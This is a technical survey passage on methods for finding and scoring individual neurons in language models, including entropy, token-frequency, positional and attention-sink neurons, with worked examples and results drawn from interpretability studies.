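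Stolfo and colleagues set entropy neurons to their average activations and measured the effect on the loss. Holding the divisor fixed removed around 80% of that effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. A high ρ is therefore evidence that a neuron acts through the divisor, but it doesn't measure how much of the neuron's effect arises that way.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later removed this mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the divisor in each of GPT-2's normalization steps with a fixed number, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model to adapt. The loss of the largest version, GPT-2 XL, rose by only about 0.03, and the entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models. A fixed divisor would also leave the neuron in the worked example with no effect, although its ρ would still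 be 1.

Ignoring changes in the divisor also causes errors for other components. Baroni and colleagues measured each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token in the original GPT-2 Small and compared it with the usual estimate, which holds the divisor fixed. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the effect.

### What entropy neurons do on real text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, limits the model's confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model became much more confident on the copy, and the neuron became more active. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average on the original passage, the entropy of the model's predictions on the copy fell by up to 70%. In natural text with a repeated six-token phrase, it fell by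 up to 20%.

This hedging slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents a large loss when it is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. The neuron's activity depends on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. When the researchers forced the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4.

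These experiments used GPT-2 and artificial or very short repetitions. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, tested whether the same thing happens when newer models answer questions from a supplied passage. They fixed the 30 last-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar at their average activations. The answers became less uncertain in all three models tested, while doing the same to 50 random neurons from that layer changed almost nothing. LogitVar therefore identified neurons that affect entropy, even without requiring a large weight norm.

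That requirement can exclude the right neurons. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that the neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ in Llama-3-8B have relatively short writing vectors. They selected neurons by these two scores alone, and tested whether entropy neurons affect whether a model follows the prompt or what it learned in training. For example, if the prompt is "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", the answer "Italy" comes from the context, "France" comes from stored knowledge, and anything else counts as neither.

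They set the selected neurons, at most 0.2% of the last layer, to their average activations and counted how often the source of the answer changed. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of equal size, whose averages are in brackets:

| | Source changed, all prompts | Percentile among random sets | From neither to context | From stored knowledge to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
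| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The fourth column supports this in every model except Mistral-7B, though the answers that changed had originally come from neither the context nor stored knowledge. The evidence that these neurons stop the context from overriding stored knowledge is much weaker. In three of the five models, ablating them switched answers from stored knowledge to the context less often than ablating random neurons did.

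The small number of changes fits the mechanism, because the study always took the highest-scoring token, and dividing all logits by the same number can't change which is highest. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, whose normalization adds no bias, the changed answers must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on individual logits. The results also depend heavily on the replacement value. When the researchers raised the neurons to three standard deviations above their average (or to their highest recorded value, if that was lower), the source changed for 99.5% of the prompts in Llama-3-8B.

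### Neurons that follow word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which change the logits directly, but in a pattern that can't be seen from the top of a token list. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in text. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which models tend to fall back on when they have little other information.

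To find these neurons in Pythia 410M, the researchers counted the tokens in its training data, took the logarithms of the frequencies and subtracted their mean. This gave a frequency direction v in the space of logits. They then ablated each neuron, which changed the logits from l to l′, and undid the part of the change that lies along v:

l̃ = l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²) v

If l̃ gives nearly the same loss as the original logits, the neuron acted mainly by changing the logits of common tokens relative to those of rare ones. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the neurons that showed this most clearly.

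Even someone who notices the pattern in a neuron's weights can draw the wrong conclusion from it, because the weights show which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses but not what the model would predict without it. When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M becomes more active, the model's output moves closer to the overall token frequencies and becomes less confident. Yet the neuron's writing vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which would seem to move the output away from those frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and the model gives it an average probability of 8%, suppressing "the" brings the prediction closer to the true frequency.

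### Large weights with no function

A weight can also be large even though the connection it suggests plays no part in the model's behaviour. This happens because of superposition, in which a language model represents far more tokens and concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular, so three evenly spaced directions have a cosine of −0.5 between each pair, and writing along one also changes the values along the other two. Some of the model's weights are side effects of this overlap. Researchers call them interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

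Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic (2026, Transformer Circuits Thread) identified such weights in a small trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization, so the direct effect of one unit on another is a fixed product of matrices, called a virtual weight. Because neurons are polysemantic, the researchers replaced the MLP's neurons with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using features that are rarely active. This gave 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

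One of them belongs to the token "IN", the second-to-last piece of "ACETYLCHOLINE". The next token should be "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions". In the entire training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. The weight involves only tokens and logits, so the transcoder can't have caused the error.

Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. The helpfulness of a weight is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the output, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads from a unit with activation s to a token with probability p, it is

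effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

The size of a weight is a poor guide to its effectiveness, which also depends on the token's probability. If s is 1, a weight of 5 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000125. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.42, more than 30,000 times as much. In the trained model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted by effectiveness instead of size, "E" moved to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

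A feature's largest weights sometimes match what it responds to. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, they promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script weights down the list but left some harmful weights among those ranked most effective.

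Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size did much more damage. But even the remaining weights are too many to read. In a random sample, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would amount to more than 150 million in the whole model.

Anthropic had earlier found signs of the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Many of its virtual weights connect features that were never active together over millions of tokens. No one has tested whether these weights help or harm Haiku's predictions.

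### Checking the weights with single tokens

A cheap way to filter out false connections is to run the model on one token at a time. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, built this check into WeightLens, a method that describes transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Its steps are:

1. Project the feature's reading vector onto the token embeddings and keep the tokens that stand out, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the mean.
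2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add their tokens to the candidates.
3. Run each candidate through the model on its own and keep it only if the feature becomes active.

WeightLens needs no collection of texts, but its last step means it is not strictly a weight-only measure. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature in layer 20 responds to the word "all", but the tokens that best match its reading vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Much of the feature's input comes from another feature in layer 18, whose projection correctly gives "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens's second step follows this connection to the right word, and its third discards the wrong ones.

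The method found at least one working token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Most of the other features probably depend on context, especially in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Descriptions based on activating texts were also worse for features with no working token.

The check can also throw out a real connection. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B is active on Python code that draws charts. It has a strong connection from an earlier feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted", which makes sense, but neither word activates the layer 3 feature on its own. The word "receptor" does activate it, so WeightLens describes the feature by that word and misses the code. Such omissions show up in the overall evaluation, where WeightLens descriptions were generally better than activation-based ones at specifying something that activates the feature,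 but worse at covering everything that does.

### Which errors need data to correct

The weights determine what a model would output on any text, but not which texts occur. A better weight measure can therefore correct an error only if the missing information is about the model itself. Overlap with the near-null space finds entropy neurons because it compares two parts of the model. Tracing connections back through earlier layers recovers "all" because it also uses only information in the model. Token frequency neurons are an intermediate case, since finding them requires word counts from a corpus, but the counts can be compared with the projected logits without running the model.

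Measuring the weights alone cannot show that "utions" never follows "IN", because that is a fact about the training text. The same limit applies to features that need a particular context, because the text has to supply that context. Inputs that arrive through attention are a common reason why measures based on weights fail in this way.

Measuring how much a model uses a neuron also requires running the model on data. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons in base models and in versions after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norms, it selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The two versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and the paper concluded that these neurons cannot explain why the versions differ in confidence. But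 the neurons' activity depends on all the earlier layers, which post-training also changes, so two models with identical entropy neurons could use them very differently. Only recorded activations would show this. The norm threshold is another weakness, because it can exclude entropy neurons like those in Llama-3-8B.

Using data requires a lot of computation. Turner and colleagues ran their one-layer model on about 537 million tokens to measure the effectiveness of every virtual weight. To measure helpfulness, they used a billion tokens and could cover only a sample of 7,765 weights. They expect neither measure to scale well to the largest models, except for weights that lead directly to the logits.

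## How are neurons located while the model processes text?

Activation-based measures start from a_i(t), the activation of neuron i at token t, which researchers record while the model processes text.

### Counting and averaging activations

Three summaries need nothing but the recordings:

frequency = share of tokens on which a_i(t) > 0

mean = average of a_i(t) over all tokens

maximum = largest a_i(t) on any token

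Ranking neurons by their maximum activation can give the opposite order from ranking them by how often they activate or by their mean activation. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on every token, and another has 50 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher frequency (100% against 0.1%) and the higher mean (1 against 0.05), but the second has the higher maximum. Frequency is useful for finding neurons that specialize in one kind of text. *Language-Specific Neurons*, for example, compares how often each neuron fires in different languages.

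These summaries leave out what the neuron writes, so a neuron can score high without affecting the answer. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7B. They boosted or suppressed the neurons with high activations for each question and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. For school subjects, the change was just as large on unrelated questions as on related ones. For facts in six languages, it was only 1.1 times as large on related questions as on unrelated ones.

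### From activation to effect

Contrastive scores remove neurons that respond to everything. They compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as x = "The parents" and x′ = "The parent":

difference = a_i(x) − a_i(x′)

A large difference doesn't mean that the model uses the distinction. Multiplying the size of the activation by the length of the writing vector, |a_i| × ‖w_out‖, gives the length of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. This product leaves out the vector's direction, so it doesn't show which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

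Gradients can be used to estimate how a neuron affects a chosen output, such as m, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The gradient ∂m/∂a_i is the rate at which m changes with the neuron's activation a_i, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every neuron. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how far m would fall if the neuron were set to zero. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient by the difference in the neuron's activation between two prompts, which estimates how m would change if the neuron took its value from the other prompt.

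Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Activation on "The parents" | Activation on "The parent" | Length of writing vector | Gradient of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Four measures rank them in four different orders:

| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 4 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Difference between prompts | 0 | 4 | 1 | B, C, A |
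| Activation × length | 3 | 4 | 6 | C, B, A |
| Activation × gradient | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2 | C, A, B |

Neuron A is the most active and favours "are", but it does so equally on both prompts, so it can't help the model tell plural from singular. Neuron B distinguishes the prompts best, but its gradient suggests it hardly matters.

The gradient could be misleading, because it describes only small changes around the current activation. Suppose B raises m by 1 per unit up to an activation of 2, and by only 0.1 per unit after that. At its actual activation of 4, the gradient is 0.1 and the score is 0.4, but setting B to zero would lower m by 2.2. Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline b to the actual activation:

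IG_i = (a_i − b) × average gradient between b and a_i

With a baseline of zero, B scores 4 × 0.55 = 2.2. If A and C affect m linearly, their scores stay at 1.2 and 2, and B moves from last place to first. The baseline can also be the activation on the contrasting prompt.

Researchers approximate the integral by sampling the gradient at a few points on the path. If they moved one neuron at a time, the exact integral would equal the effect of resetting that neuron, so they could ablate it instead. The method saves time only when many neurons move together, but then each neuron's score also depends on the others. For gated MLPs, Chen and colleagues scale only the factor W_in x and hold the gate fixed. This gives the same score as scaling the whole activation, since the activation is proportional to that factor.

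### Replacing gradients with relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation works back through the layers from the model's output, at each step dividing the output among the components that produced it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the resulting coefficients in place of gradients in attribution patching. The score is still a difference in activation multiplied by a coefficient, and computing it still takes only one backward pass.

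Arora and colleagues apply RelP to single neurons. On the backward pass, they hold three quantities constant at the values they had on the text: the divisor in each normalization, the attention weights, and the factor σ(x) in the SiLU function, x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. At x = −1.28, for example, SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28, and its slope is zero. Multiplying x by the ordinary gradient therefore attributes none of the −0.28 to x. With σ(x) held at 0.22, the slope is 0.22, and the product is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28.

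A gated neuron also multiplies two factors, and each would receive full credit for the product. If the factors are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but each factor times its gradient is also 6, so the credit adds up to 12. The "half rule" halves each factor's credit to 3, which brings the total back to 6. Without it, attribution would double at every gated MLP along a path.

Treating these quantities as constants also leaves some effects out of a neuron's score, such as changing where a later head attends or, for an entropy neuron, changing the final divisor. RelP should therefore score an entropy neuron in the last layer close to zero, even if removing the neuron clearly changes the model's confidence.

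Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked their estimates against activation patching, which swaps in a component's output from another prompt and reruns the model. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP's advantage was not as large when Arora and colleagues ran it on a benchmark for finding the attention heads and MLP blocks behind a behaviour. In Llama 3.1, RelP and a plain gradient method both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection. Neither comparison involved single neurons.

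### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou avoid backward passes altogether. They compute a neuron's score for an answer token w as

score = log p(w | r + a_i w_out) − log p(w | r)

Here r is the residual stream at the last position just before the MLP adds its output, and the logit lens gives p. Although the method is called static, it runs text through the model to get r and a_i.

The logarithm matters because probabilities are tiny in the middle layers. A neuron that raises the answer's probability from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 0.09 percentage points, and one that raises it from 40% to 60% adds 20. The increases in log probability are 2.3 and 0.4, so the first neuron ranks higher. In Llama-7B, which has layers 0 to 31, ranking neurons by the increase in plain probability selected only neurons from layer 23 onwards, while ranking them by the increase in log probability also selected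 neurons from layer 17.

To compare the score with seven others, Yu and Ananiadou used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept only those on which the model already ranked the right answer in its top ten and above other answers of the same type, which left 1,350 for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. Each method chose ten MLP neurons per question. They then set the parameters of these neurons to zero and measured the average probability of the right answer:

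| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Activation ÷ answer's rank in the vocabulary projection | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 ÷ answer's rank in the vocabulary projection | 5.8% | 18.1% |
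| Length of writing vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation × length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Removing the neurons selected by each of the five scores that take the answer token into account clearly lowered that token's probability, while removing those selected by the three scores that ignore it never lowered the probability by more than 0.2 percentage points. Removing the most active neurons raised the probability slightly, perhaps because some of them promote competing tokens. The vocabulary projection helped a little on its own and was much more useful when combined with activations. The comparison included no gradient or ablation methods, which Yu and Ananiadou list as a limitation.

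All these scores measure direct effects. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons they find "value neurons", and look separately for "query neurons", which contribute by activating value neurons. A value neuron is more active when the residual stream points along its reading vector k, so the query score of an earlier component that writes a vector u is the inner product u · k. If k is (1, 2), for example, a component that writes (3, 0) scores 3 and one that writes (0, 3) scores 6. The calculation assumes one reading vector per neuron, but Llama-7B's MLP neurons have two because they are gated.

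The query scores suggest a chain in which neurons in shallow and middle MLP layers activate attention value neurons, which write to the stream at the last position, and middle and later attention layers activate the MLP value neurons. When the researchers removed 1,000 shallow query neurons per question, the probability of the right answer fell by 95% in both models, compared with about 1% when they removed 1,000 random neurons. Projecting the query neurons onto the vocabulary revealed little about them, which is expected if they act mainly on other neurons.

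A small group of neurons can control the answer without accounting for most of the contributions to it. On language questions in Llama-7B, the scores of all MLP neurons added up to 2.5, and those of the top 100 to 6.4. Yu and Ananiadou describe such sums as similar, but the total for all neurons was small because large positive and negative scores almost cancelled out. The positive scores alone added up to 77.4, and the top 100 made up about 8% of that.

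### Circuits made of neurons

A ranking becomes more informative if researchers can show that the top neurons are enough to produce a behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this in their study of subject-verb agreement, which used four sentence patterns such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each pattern they scored units on 300 pairs of prompts that differ in the number of the subject. They kept the highest-scoring units as the "circuit", held the others at their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs:

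faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit kept and 0.2 with only the circuit ablated, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Ideally, faithfulness is 1, and completeness is 0 because nothing outside a perfect circuit could produce the behaviour.

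The researchers measured neurons in the MLP's hidden vector, before the down-projection multiplies it by W_out to produce the MLP's output. Earlier circuit studies had treated the output coordinates as neurons, which made neurons look much less useful than sparse autoencoder features. Circuits built from hidden neurons are 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates, partly because the hidden neurons' attribution scores are more uneven, so fewer units add up to the same total. The top output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the top hidden neurons were spread through the network.

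With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Each score took ten backward passes and was only an approximation. RelP needed one backward pass and eliminated this difference in size. It produced the circuits of about 200 neurons, which were nearly perfect in both faithfulness and completeness. The autoencoders had eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions. The comparison did not penalize them for reconstruction error, because their circuits could include that error as an extra unit. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B also showed neuron circuits close in size to autoencoder circuits.

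In the count of 200, a neuron at two token positions counts as two units. On "The secretaries near the cars", one layer 19 neuron that responds to plural subjects is among the top units at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". The units at "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers and encode whether the noun is singular or plural. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the highest-scoring neurons are in layers 29 to 31 and encode whether the verb is singular or plural.

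The connections between neurons are less sparse. Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and up to 500,000 possible connections per example, and needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. So even when 200 neurons can reproduce a behaviour, much of how they work together remains to be explained.

The researchers also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using a baseline of zero instead of a contrasting prompt. They first removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every dataset and at many positions. Of the 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named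 the capital of another state. The result shows that these groups can change the answer, but because the researchers chose the neurons and factors by hand, it doesn't show that the model relies only on these groups.

### Choices that change the ranking

The text used to score neurons affects which of their roles researchers can see. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. A neuron in layer 21 contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 1. In 99.9% of comparisons, its attribution was higher for a sum ending in 1 than for one ending in another digit. Its automatic description, based on general text that activates it strongly, mentions the word "and" before lists, so someone who read only that description would not look for the neuron in arithmetic.

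A larger set of texts also helps to filter out neurons that score high on everything. Chen and colleagues multiply a neuron's attribution on one question by

log (number of questions / (number of questions on which the neuron scores high + 1))

With 600 questions, a neuron that scores high on two of them gets a weight of 5.3, and one that scores high on 299 gets 0.7. The method also drops neurons that remain common to many questions. On the language facts, boosting neurons chosen by attribution alone moved the right answer 6.5 times as much as the answers to unrelated questions. With both steps added, the ratio was 41.2. The ratio measures specificity, so it can be high even if the right answer moves only slightly.

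The choice of output matters just as much. A neuron that adds 3 to the logits of both "are" and "is" contributes 3 to the logit of "are" but nothing to the difference between the two logits. Chen and colleagues reduce long answers to a single token by having the model reply with an option letter. But neurons that promote "A" or "B" then score high whatever the question is about, which is one reason for the filters. *NEAT* turns a neuron off and adds up the absolute changes in the log probabilities of a list of words, such as hateful ones. A neuron that suppresses hateful words can therefore rank as high as one that promotes them.

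Methods also differ in which token positions they use. Yu and Ananiadou score value neurons at the last position, while Arora and colleagues score every position separately. *NEAT* averages the last layer's vectors over all tokens and examples and feeds the result to the model as if it were a token embedding, so it needs to test each neuron only once rather than once per example. However, the model never receives such an input when it processes ordinary text, and averaging over positions can hide a neuron that acts at only one of them.

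### Negative values

Measures based on large or positive activations miss the negative side of the nonlinear function. SiLU never goes below −0.28, and GELU, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, never goes below −0.17, though their inputs, called pre-activations, can be far lower. GELU turns −1 into −0.16 and −4 into almost zero, so a neuron's activation can differ between two tokens even if both have negative pre-activations.

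In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models use this. They ran Wikipedia text from WikiText-2 through several models and recorded each neuron's pre-activations (in gated models, those of the gate). They rescaled each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1, then calculated how far the values would have to move, on average, to form a bell curve. This is called the Wasserstein distance, and the neurons with the largest distances, typically the top 1% in a layer, are called "Wasserstein neurons". The distribution of their values differs from a bell curve mostly on the negative side.

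One such neuron in Pythia 1.4B separates tokens whose input vectors are similar. Of 1,000 random pairs of tokens, the ten that the neuron separated most relative to their similarity mostly involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of those ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative but differed in size, so counting positive activations would make the neuron appear inactive on both tokens.

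To test whether the negative values matter, Kong and colleagues set them to zero in the Wasserstein neurons and left positive values alone. Doing this to 2% of neurons per layer doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and doing it to 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Changing random sets of the same size did much less damage. For a control that damaged the model equally, they made the same change to the neurons whose values were closest to a bell curve. To match the effect of 1% of Wasserstein neurons, they had to change about 35% of these neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

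The two interventions harmed different abilities. On tests that ask a model to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, only the change to Wasserstein neurons caused large drops. On eight other benchmarks, including tests of science, common sense and reading, that change raised Llama's error rate by about 4 percentage points on average, while the control raised it by about 11. The exception was TruthfulQA, where the Wasserstein change raised the error rate by 5 points and the control by 2. If the grammar tests were just easier to disrupt than the others, the control should have caused large drops on them too.

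The early layers mattered most. Changing Wasserstein neurons in Llama's first four layers alone raised the error by 20% on sentences with words like "ever", which need a negative or similar context. In Pythia 1.4B, the researchers repeated the intervention on the same group of neurons at successive stages of training. The further the group's pre-activations had moved from a bell curve, the more the intervention harmed the model's grammar. The controls showed little or no such trend.

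However, the match between the interventions depends on the text. The researchers selected the neurons on one part of WikiText-2 and equalized perplexity on another. On conversation or code, intervening on the same two sets of neurons might not do equal damage, and the Wasserstein distances could pick out different neurons.

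## What do weight-only measures miss when a neuron's role depends on token position?

A neuron's weights don't show which inputs reach it at each position in a text, so measures that use only weights can miss two kinds of neuron. Some fire only at certain positions, such as the first hundred tokens. Others write vectors that affect only attention heads, and only at tokens where a head could realistically attend to more than one token.

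Vocabulary projection is poor at finding neurons whose role depends on token position, because it compares neurons only with tokens. Older models such as GPT-2 also have a fixed vector for each position, and comparing neurons with those vectors recovers some of what the projection misses. This comparison isn't possible in most current models because they have no such vectors.

### Neurons that fire at certain positions

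GPT-2 and Meta's open OPT models learn one vector per position and add it to the token's embedding. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. While looking for neurons that never fire, they noticed some that fired only on the first few tokens, whatever the text. They then searched more broadly for position-dependent neurons, using 2,048-token texts from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code.

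They recorded only whether each neuron was active. This is a clear-cut question in OPT, whose nonlinear function (ReLU) turns every negative value into exactly zero. Their score is the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much the position reveals about whether the neuron fires:

I = (1/T) × sum over positions p of [ f(p) log(f(p) / f) + (1 − f(p)) log((1 − f(p)) / (1 − f)) ]

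Here T is the number of positions, f(p) is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is the share over all positions. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as positional if I is above 0.05. With natural logarithms and 2,048 positions, some invented neurons would score as follows:

| When the neuron fires | Score | Positional? |
|---|---|---|
| On half the tokens at every position | 0 | No |
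| On 60% of tokens in the first half of the text, 40% in the second | 0.020 | No |
| On 70% of tokens in the first half, 30% in the second | 0.082 | Yes |
| Always in the first half, never in the second | 0.693 | Yes |
| Always on the first token, never elsewhere | 0.004 | No |

The last row shows a weakness of the cut-off. The neuron depends entirely on position, but it fires at so few positions that knowing the position adds little information on average. If a neuron fires only on an unbroken run of tokens at the start, that run must be at least 18 tokens long for the neuron to pass, so the score can miss the kind of neuron that prompted the search.

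Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons that passed into four types:

| Type | Firing pattern |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Switches on and off repeatedly as the position increases |
| Both extremes | Always active in one range and never in another, usually with a single switch |
| One extreme | Always active in some range, or never active in some range, but not both |
| Other | Firing rate depends on position without staying at 0% or 100% |

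In the strong version of the first three types, the firing rate is exactly 0% or 100% in the relevant ranges, and in the weak version it is only close to those values. A strong oscillatory neuron depends on position alone. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten of them, with similar patterns shifted relative to each other. Together they cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant.

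Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons with one extreme also replace neurons with both. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models track absolute position less precisely. Training time may be part of the reason. Of the 125-million-parameter models they trained for 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches, only the one trained longest had oscillatory neurons, so the large OPT models might develop them if trained longer relative to their size.

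Gurnee and colleagues applied the same procedure to GPT-2 and found position neurons with various patterns, concentrated in the first three layers. Some of these neurons recur in models trained from different random starting points. The researchers found this surprising because the model could have learned the same information directly in its position vectors.

Voita and colleagues report as an observation, without a statistic, that the writing vectors of strong positional neurons do not seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens. If this is right, ranking neurons by the kurtosis of their projected logits would tend to miss them.

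Neither study removed the position neurons alone to see what the model loses. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) ablated all the neurons that recur across training runs, and ablating those in the first layer did by far the most damage. But the early layers of GPT-2 also contain many neurons that detect single words, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage came from losing position information.

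### Neurons that switch attention heads off

An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the current token and compares it with a key from each token up to that point. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the head writes a weighted sum of what it reads from those tokens. Because the weights must sum to 1, the head attends somewhere even when no token is relevant, often to the first token. Researchers call a token that draws this attention an attention sink.

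An attention head that attends to the first token, known as the sink, can have almost no effect. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply elsewhere when the previous token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the vector the median head writes when reading the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

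*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as a gate. If the first token contributes nothing, the head writes what it would have written without that token, multiplied by

g = 1 − attention to the first token = sigmoid(L − s₁)

Here s₁ is the first token's score and L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. Suppose there is one other token, with a score of 2, and a neuron adds its activation to the first token's score:

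| Neuron's activation | Score of first token | Attention to first token | Gate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 5 | 95% | 0.05 |

At an activation of 3, the neuron nearly switches the head off, although it may not favour any token in the vocabulary. The same activation would not change the attention pattern at the first position, where the head can attend only to the first token, and it would have little effect wherever the head already gives that token nearly all its attention.

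Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons with a score for each pair of neuron and head:

h = w_out · (W_Qᵀ k₁)

W_Q is the matrix that produces the head's queries, k₁ is the first token's key, and w_out is the neuron's writing vector scaled to length 1. When h is positive, a positive activation turns the query towards k₁, which should weaken the head.

The score needs almost no data. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) explain in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the first token can attend only to itself, so its state at every layer depends only on which token it is. If every text begins with the same marker, k₁ is a constant that researchers can compute by running the model on that marker alone. Qwen models add no marker, so their k₁ changes with the first token.

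A high h still doesn't prove that the neuron switches the head off. The formula leaves out the keys of all other tokens, so a neuron that raises every token's score by the same amount can have a high h without changing the head's attention. The formula also doesn't account for when the neuron fires.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect with path ablation. They deleted one neuron's contribution from one head's input at one token, left the rest of that input unchanged, and measured the change in the head's attention to the first token and in the length of its output vector. They repeated this on random tokens in the second half of the context, because early tokens have few others to attend to.

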